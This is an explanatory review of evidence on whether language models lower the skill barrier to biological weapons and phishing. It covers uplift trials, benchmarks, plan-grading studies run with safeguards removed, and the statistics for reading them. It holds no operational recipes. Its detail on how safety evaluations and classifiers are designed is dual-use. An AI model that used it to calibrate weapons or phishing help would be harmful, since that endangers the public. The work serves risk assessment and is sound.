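# Do language models lower the skill barrier to unconventional weapons and phishing? The evidence on uplift

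## What does it mean to say that a model lowers the skill barrier?

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions and write prose or code on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on them. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have asked whether these models make it easier for untrained people to plan or make unconventional weapons (biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear) or to carry out phishing. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get a click, a password or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. Both weapons and phishing are dual-use problems because the abilities involved also have legitimate uses. For example, a model that helps a payroll office write reminders can also help a scammer imitate them.

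The help a model gives is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, defines it in much the same way in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Measuring uplift therefore requires a control group of participants who get no model or, in phishing, recipients who get no model-written text. Researchers often report uplift as a risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. If 20 people in 100 finish a task with a model and 10 in 100 finish it without one, the risk ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the two success rates are the same.

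### Why a correct answer is not yet uplift

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. In this trial, 1,298 people in the UK read short accounts of an illness, written by doctors, and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some consulted one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which newer models have since overtaken). The control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly web search and their own knowledge. When given the accounts directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

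In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. A relevant condition still came up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer.

The 94.9% measures raw capability, which is how well a model scores on a task when researchers test it without a human user. How much that capability helps a person depends partly on elicitation, which means getting the model to give the best help it can. A beginner may be bad at this. The benefit also depends on workflow integration, which means building the model into the steps, tools and files a person works with, so that it does more than answer questions. For instance, a medical chatbot that could read the patient's record would rely less on what the patient thought to mention.

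A model can help novices even when they do worse with it than it does alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet, although the models often scored higher by themselves.

"Uplift" is an awkward term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that it implies improvement, although a comparison can show no effect or, as in the medical trial, a negative one. Organisations also use it differently. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one version of a model to the next.

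The baseline for comparison also changes. Search engines now show model-written answers above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to turn that feature off. A trial run this way measures how much models add to an internet without them. That is probably more than the newest model adds for people who already have last year's models.

A novice is a person with little or no training in the task, but each study sets its own cut-off. Zhang and colleagues studied people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, including science and engineering students and people from philosophy and English. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. For its biological scenarios, participants needed at least one college course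 in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in one. A result for one group is weak evidence about the other, because someone without such a course may not know what to ask, and someone close to finishing a degree may need less help.

### From one person's gain to expected harm

Uplift describes how one kind of person does at one task. Whether it makes the world more dangerous depends on the expected harm, the average damage to be expected in a year, which is a product of four factors:

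expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody interfered × chance that nobody stops it × harm done by a success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of attempts by the probability that an attempt is completed and the amount of harm that follows. It then compares the result with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Risk analysts in other industries multiply factors in the same way.

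A model could change any of the four factors. It could raise the number of attempts by making a project look feasible to people who would otherwise have dropped it. In phishing, it could raise that number without any new criminals, because one sender can write to thousands of people. Most uplift trials try to measure the chance of success. A model could also increase the harm per success by steering an attacker towards a richer victim or a more harmful weapon.

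Advice from a model on avoiding attention would lower a would-be attacker's chance of being stopped. Safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules a company puts around a model, might raise it, because typing a question into a company's chatbot leaves a record that reading a library book does not.

The factor that matters most seems to vary with the kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack using similar factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. These estimates come from the judgement of experts and of language models playing experts, and the paper advises against basing decisions on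 the exact numbers.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers one narrow case, in which a lone attacker or very small group tries to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates that if a future model could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the number of people able to make such a virus would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from this source would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of able people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly able people lack advanced training in biology, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try than trained biologists are.

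Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with the second figure ranging from 1,200 to 305,000. Because that range is so wide, the calculation is more useful for seeing which assumptions most affect the result than for the result itself.

### The stages of an attempt

An attempt has to get through several stages, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each one. Broadly, someone who wants a weapon has to choose one, get what it requires, make it and deliver it. The Frontier Model Forum divides the biological case into six steps, from the first idea to amplifying the effects. Someone who sends phishing emails has to choose targets, research them, write the message, get it delivered, and then use what comes back, such as a password.

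A gain at one stage matters little if another stage still blocks the attempt. Suppose a model raises the chance of passing one stage from 10% to 90%, but only one attempt in a thousand passes a second stage, and success at the remaining stages is certain. The overall chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The risk ratio is 9, but more than 99.9% of attempts still fail. The practical effect depends on the number of attempts. The change would add 8,000 victims across ten million phishing emails, but it would almost certainly add no successes across five attempts at a weapon.

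For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) cautions that information alone may not be enough, because a person also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. In phishing, a spam filter may catch the message, and a stolen password may be useless on an account that also requires a code from the owner's phone. But if nearly all attempts fail at a single stage, help with that stage can make the whole attack possible, which is why Murray, Barrett and colleagues want risk models to identify such bottlenecks first.

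Text also plays a different part in phishing than in weapons development. A phishing email is text, so a model that writes a good one has completed the writing stage. For a weapon, text only provides instructions that someone must then carry out, which may require tacit knowledge, or know-how gained by practice that is hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person in biology.

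### Why weapons and phishing are worth studying together

Researchers can test phishing almost directly. An institution agrees to take part, its staff receive harmless test emails, and the researchers measure the click rate, which is the share of recipients who press the link. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues did this with about 7,700 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The test was part of a university's phishing-awareness training and was coordinated with its data protection office, security team and administration. A click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, but it shows how a real target behaves, and actual attacks are common enough to compare the results with.

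Nobody can run the equivalent trial for a weapon. Researchers instead give participants harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills, or ask them for written plans that experts grade. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the company's written-plan trials "imperfect proxies", since a real attempt also depends on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. The company ran those trials on models with the safeguards removed, so they test the worst case rather than the help a member of the public would get.

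There is also little history to check the estimates against, because biological attacks have been very rare. With phishing, unlike weapons research, one can follow a gain at one stage and see how much of it reaches the victim. But phishing is an imperfect guide to weapons, because writing makes up much more of the work.

### Two studies from 2023

Much of the early worry about language models and biological weapons goes back to a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour testing whether GPT-4 and other chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens, outlined how scientists obtain them and pointed to published methods. Soice and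 colleagues concluded that models would make such agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They acknowledged, however, that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic.

The conclusion went well beyond the exercise, which the paper describes as "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked with the internet alone, a gap that Gupta and colleagues also note, so it is unknown how far the same students would have got with a search engine. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so it is hard to tell which findings came from the chatbots. Unlike most novices, they had already heard experts lecture on biological risk. They did no laboratory work, so the exercise tested only the stages that a person can complete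 at a desk. It did show that chatbots would provide a good deal of relevant information in an hour.

The phishing counterpart, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023), appeared a month earlier. Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual messages to more than 600 British members of parliament, based on their public biographies. Each message cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell's argument was mainly economic. Attackers used to have to research each target and tailor the message themselves, which was worthwhile only for the richest or most powerful targets. If a model does that work for almost nothing, tailored attacks on ordinary people become profitable. Of the four factors, this claim concerns the number of attempts, and it could hold even if a model wrote no better than a competent fraudster.

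Hazell judged the messages realistic, while granting that parts read as exaggerated or contrived. But Hazell never sent them, as Czybik and colleagues observe, so the study has no click rate. It also had no human-written emails for comparison.

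## How is uplift measured, and what can each test show?

Neither of the 2023 studies had a comparison group, and much of the work since then has aimed to add one. There are now six main kinds of evidence, listed here from furthest from real harm to closest: question benchmarks, expert grading of written plans, controlled trials on a computer, controlled trials in a laboratory, field experiments on people who receive emails, and companies' records of misuse.

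Evidence isn't stronger just because it is closer to real harm. Anyone who has a benchmark's questions can repeat the test, even though it is far removed from an attack. Misuse records concern real offenders, but nobody knows how well those offenders would have done without a model. The six kinds of evidence also measure different things, so the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work.

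### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers give the questions to a model and compare its score with those of people or earlier models. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for picking out all the true ones and no others. Someone marking statements at random would get a 4-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a 10-statement question right 1 time in 1,024.

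Experts averaged about 22% on this test, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except language models and colleagues, so a low score doesn't imply ignorance. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives more recent scores for models working alone.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Average score | Source |
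|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with 2025 models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% | *Section 2* |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% | *Section 2* |

A benchmark score is evidence of raw capability. It is easy to update, because researchers can run the same questions on each new model. Benchmarks also used to be good at ruling out danger, because a model that can't answer an expert's questions is unlikely to be a good coach. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, explains in an essay by a co-author of a large laboratory trial that companies relied on this reasoning until models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. A high score is much harder to interpret than a low one, because company thresholds generally concern what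 a person could do with a model's help. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

One reason is that experts write the questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the report of that laboratory trial, points out that benchmark questions are written in correct technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Another reason is that the test material can be cleaner than real laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks on raw experimental data, partly because tests built on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images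 of ordinary laboratory work.

Test-takers can also find published questions online. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants did so for two other benchmarks, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. The web pages containing the questions may also have been in a model's training data.

### Expert grading of written plans

In a plan-grading study, some participants write a plan or laboratory protocol with a model and others with only the internet, and experts score the results. This tests something closer to actual harm than a benchmark does, because participants have to decide what to ask and put the answers together. It can show that a model improves the plans and protocols people write.

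A better score may not make a plan more likely to work. According to *Section 2*, people who wrote virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The written protocols improved, but if any one of those failures is enough to make the project fail, a plan with four will fail just like a plan with seven. The comparison is also between two models, so it measures how much more the new model helps than the old one, not how much more it helps than a search engine.

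Graders can also mistake a polished answer for a sound one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores just by making answers more fluent or longer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with a model were about 38 words longer, had more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear. A grader who likes long, orderly answers would overstate uplift. A grader who recognises the style may also guess which group the writer was in.

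The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested protocols in a laboratory instead of relying on a grader's opinion of whether they are feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news article on UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes a test of whether non-experts could write feasible protocols for recreating a virus. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to succeed with models as with the internet alone. Being able to write a feasible protocol doesn't mean a non-expert could carry it out.

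### Controlled trials on a computer and in a laboratory

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model. With enough people, the groups should differ only in their access to the model, so the researchers can attribute a difference in results to it. In a trial on a computer, the result is an answer, a design or a piece of code.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to work either with or without models throughout. Another ten, from fields such as English and political science, alternated between having models and not having them from one task to the next. Alternating controls for differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. But what a participant learns from a model in one task may help them in a later task without it, which would make the measured uplift too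 small.

Such a trial can show that models change what people achieve at a desk, but it cannot show whether those people could do the lab work, because they never attempt it. Tasks that are too hard can also hide uplift. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. When almost everyone in both groups fails, a trial cannot distinguish a useless model from one that would help with easier tasks.

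Laboratory trials add the physical work, so assessors can measure what participants produce rather than judge whether a plan sounds right. These trials are slow, and for safety they use harmless tasks in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped. According to METR, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively by METR's figures, so finding staff who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than money.

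Small laboratory studies can be useful even without statistically significant results. The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had too few participants to produce such results, but it argues that watching people work with a model has value apart from testing hypotheses. The researchers used these observations to identify several points at which controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work.

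### Emails to real recipients, and records of misuse

A phishing trial compares the click rates for model-written and human-written test emails, so it can show which emails deceive more real recipients. The result depends on the human-written emails used for comparison, since almost any tailored email may beat a generic template. If the institution lets the test emails past its spam filter, the click rate also doesn't account for filtering, which stops many real attacks.

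Companies' records of misuse are evidence of real attempts and of what the users wanted, but they can't establish uplift because there is no control group. A fraudster who used a chatbot might have written the same email without it. The records also cover only users the company caught, so they may miss careful users and they exclude anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. A company that improves its detection will report more misuse even if the actual amount stays the same.

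A lack of incidents is weak evidence for similar reasons. Suppose three years pass without a model-assisted attack of a given kind. By the statistical rule of three, that record alone would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one attack a year.

### Differences, ratios and intervals

The simplest measure of uplift is the absolute difference, the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 2, but the absolute differences are 1 and 40 percentage points. To estimate how many more people would succeed, you need the absolute difference, or the ratio and the starting rate. AISI's "almost five times" could describe a rise from 1% to just under 5% or from 15% to just under 75%.

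Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to confuse with a risk ratio. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Zhang and colleagues' fourfold gain in accuracy (4.16) is an odds ratio. In their estimates, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of those two rates, the risk ratio, is closer to 3.5, and the absolute difference is about 12 percentage points. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

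Every such figure comes from a limited number of people, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Informally, the interval contains the values that fit the data reasonably well.

On the main measure in the 153-person laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The absolute difference is −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79, which looks like a slight disadvantage for the people with models. But the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If one success had fallen in the other group, making it 5 of 77 against 4 of 76, the ratio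 would have been 1.23 and the headline might have been different.

People often read "no statistically significant difference" as "no difference". Here it means that the trial couldn't tell.

### How many people a trial needs

The chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is its power. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. They also commonly use a two-sided 5% test, which accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. With p₁ for the success rate without the model and p₂ for the rate with it, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

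n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% requires 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356, or roughly 320 people per group, more than four times the size of the groups in the laboratory trial. The same formula gives the figures for smaller and larger effects.

| Success rate without a model | Success rate with a model | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
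|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.5 | about 1,090 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 3 | about 100 |

Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder for novices than expected. After the trial, the researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

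Most trials face the same difficulty. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies on biology, cybersecurity, education and other subjects. The median study had 110 participants in total. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a stricter 0.5% significance threshold for new causal claims, which would raise the number of participants needed from 320 to about 540.

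Researchers can get more information from a small group by scoring each step of a task instead of only the final result, as some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend. But measuring more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. With eight independent outcomes and no real effects, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. If researchers register their list of outcomes before they see the data, it is harder to single out a chance result afterwards.

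### Design choices that change the result

Even a large trial can give the wrong answer to a government's or company's question, and methodologists distinguish three ways this happens. A trial lacks construct validity if its task doesn't measure the ability of interest, internal validity if something other than the model could have caused the difference in results, and external validity if the result would not hold for other people, settings or models.

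**Stand-in tasks.** Experienced researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, said that good stand-in tasks are hard to build and that their quality is hard to judge. Small decisions can have large effects. In one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper. The control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, whereas models helped on all seven of the other benchmarks. The researchers suspect that handing over the paper removed the searching that models would have helped with. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

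Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so their trial tested what models can do for a novice without those filters. A trial with the safeguards on measures what the public gets, but a low result could come from a weak model or from a strong filter that may not last. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. That figure is worrying, but a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a count of blocked requests would be.

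**Skill at using models.** Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general training in using language models before assigning them to groups. This evened out their starting points, but four hours may be little compared with months of daily use. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift now and succeed six months later with the same tool. The later result may matter more for safety decisions, because a company releasing a model has to consider how people will use it for years.

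The amount of time participants get affects how much uplift a test measures. In most of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, scores rose over time in the group with models and stayed nearly flat in the control group, so a shorter session would have shown less uplift. Time limits also affect comparisons with experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models beat experts who had no models and at most half an hour per question. That result is not evidence that novices would beat experts who had the same tools.

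**AI in the control group.** A trial can underestimate uplift if people in the control group use AI, either by opening a chatbot or by reading AI answers in search results. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one. If a quarter of the control group uses a model anyway, the group's success rate rises to 12.5%, and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

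Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have a chatbot, so they can't be blinded as patients in a drug trial are with a placebo. Those with a chatbot may try harder because they expect it to work, and those in the control group may feel disadvantaged and give up sooner. The assessors can still be blinded. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under coded names and mixed those from both groups before testing.

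Researchers can't recruit actual terrorists for a trial, so they rely on students and other volunteers. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people who did the written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good answers. They argue that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persevere. A determined attacker might get more from a model than a bored participant does, but might also get further without one, so it isn't clear whether low motivation makes the measured uplift too high or too low.

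Models can change or go out of date during a study. METR counted four new leading models released while the laboratory trial was running. A company can also update a model without telling anyone, so a participant in August may be using a different version from a participant in June. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had started to refuse more requests during the design of a study.

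Publication adds another delay, as the laboratory trial ended in August 2025 but its results appeared in February 2026. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that its models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They also found that many participants had been recorded as passing one desk-based step when their notebooks showed otherwise. The main count of 4 against 5 still stands, but it describes mid-2025 models, and the miscoded step affects explanations of why people failed.

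To deal with the delay, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every new model. This would work only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, a trial that finds a problem six months later comes too late.

### The critique by Peppin and colleagues

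*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues) reviewed the public evidence in late 2024, before any of the larger trials, and concluded that it did not support the strong claims then in circulation. The review found four studies of people using language models to plan biological attacks. One was the MIT class exercise. Two others, by RAND with 45 participants and by OpenAI with 100, included an internet-only comparison group, and neither found statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not give the number of participants. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, took part in all but the class exercise.

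Peppin and colleagues also objected that the studies covered only information and planning. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later stages of making a weapon. They recommended studying the whole chain, paying more attention to specialised biological models than to general chatbots, and running better-controlled tests. They presented biological harm from AI as a future risk and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

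The critique was right about the claims of danger, but in places it made the opposite claim too strongly. Peppin and colleagues wrote that access to the models of the time "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. Small studies without significant results can't establish that, just as 4 successes against 5 can't. The evidence in 2024 was too thin to support a confident conclusion in either direction.

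Later trials have met several of the objections. Both Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues compared people with models to people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome in advance, blinded the assessors and had novices do physical laboratory work, which none of the four early studies did. The review is now out of date on the narrower question of whether models help novices with biology on a computer, because Zhang and colleagues found a large effect, with a confidence interval well above 1. The advice to concentrate on specialised models is also out of date, since general-purpose models now score more than twice as high as experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

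The request for whole-chain evidence remains largely unmet. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Reporting is also still patchy. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or wrote a plan. Three of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed were likely never to be published because of security or commercial concerns.

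## Do models help people answer biology questions and write better plans?

Untrained people answer hard biology questions much better with a model's help. Models also improve the protocols and plans that trained biologists write, but no biologist in Anthropic's 2026 trials wrote one without serious faults. The evidence on untrained people comes mainly from one trial, and the evidence on biologists comes from a series of small ones.

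### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks. Ten people from outside science worked through the six sets of written questions over two months, with a limit of 1.5 to 6 hours per question. The 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds could all program, and most of them did a single long task, either a coding problem with a five-hour limit or a virology design exercise with a 13-hour limit. Participants in the model group could switch between several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answer against another's.

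| Task | Average score, internet only | Average score, with models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

On another of the coding tasks, both groups scored zero.

Across the whole trial, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, and the odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5%, the two ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. So even the low end more than doubles the novices' accuracy, and even the high end leaves them wrong on nearly three quarters of the questions. (The 5% and 17% come from a statistical model that adjusts for variability, so they aren't simple averages of the scores in the table.)

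Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with disease-causing organisms, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts scored higher on a test of common molecular biology techniques, 32.5% to 25.3%. The novices had 90 minutes per question, three times the experts' limit, but the comparison is still useful for judging whether someone with a chatbot needs to find a biologist to answer questions like these.

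The participants' written responses give some idea of how the models helped. The share of responses in which participants corrected a major error was about 37 percentage points higher with models, although the interval runs from 6 to 67. Participants did not clearly do more or less independent research with models. They most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% named error detection. Most tried to check the models' output, but participants still scored lower than the models alone on many of the sets.

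Models also made people more confident, and often too confident. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers, but that judgement was still poor. A confident mistake can do more harm in a long project than on a test, where it only loses a mark, because someone who feels certain has no reason to go back and look for the error.

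The same ten people answered all the written questions, and a different ten might have done noticeably better or worse. Some of the biology novices in the trial had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts, so the trial may overstate how much a typical member of the public would gain.

The study's other weaknesses seem less serious. It was not blinded, a few people found test questions online, and some of the control group may have used chatbots without being detected. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. These problems seem unlikely to have produced a fivefold difference on the virology test.

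Zhang and colleagues go further in their discussion than their results support, writing that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". The trial supports the part about expertise, at least for questions that someone can answer at a desk, but it can't support the part about tacit knowledge because no participant did laboratory work.

### The plan-writing studies of 2024

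Answering a question is easier than writing a plan, because whoever wrote the question has already decided what matters. Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested planning in RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They asked small teams to play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models.

The main comparison covered 36 of the study's 45 participants, who included experts, students and novices. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans and those written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The novices' plans had flaws serious enough to make success extremely unlikely.

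Those 36 participants worked in teams of three, so they produced only 12 plans, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. The teams also used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, so the study tested 2023 models with their safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was a larger study that used a research version of GPT-4 with some of that restriction removed. Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Graders scored their answers to planning tasks out of 10.

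| Average gain from GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of the four gains is statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A real gain of a point or so could easily have gone undetected. The completeness scores need extra caution because a chatbot makes it easy to write a longer answer.

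Neither study is a good guide to current models, because a null result for GPT-4 is very weak evidence about how much a 2026 model would help the same people.

### Anthropic's trials in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has since run the longest series of plan-writing trials. In March 2025 it reported that its model gave novices some help, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues say the company's 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

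In late 2025, Anthropic gave the task to biologists with doctorates to test Claude Opus 4.5. The ten who had the model scored 1.97 times as high as the eleven who had only the internet. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in April 2026 in that model's system card, the safety report the company publishes with each release.

The participants in Anthropic's 2026 trial were biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence work. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, a task already described in published research. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. In five other runs, the model worked alone. Some summaries add these runs to the 28 people and report 33 participants.

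Graders used a 96-point scoring guide that included 18 critical points, where any one failure would make the whole procedure fail. People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group and averaged 4.3 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

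One account gives average overall scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, but *Section 2* puts the internet-only group at 0.27. People with the model therefore scored about 1.7 or 2.4 times as high as those without it, depending on which figure is right. The figures may differ because Anthropic's chart also shows results from the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group.

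A rough calculation shows why the number of critical failures is more informative than the score. Suppose every protocol has the same chance of passing each of the 18 points, and that passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing another. The chance of passing all 18 is then:

chance of no critical failure = (1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸

| Average critical failures | Chance that a protocol has none |
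|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | about 1 in 3,700 |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | about 1 in 140 |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's line) | about 1 in 7 |

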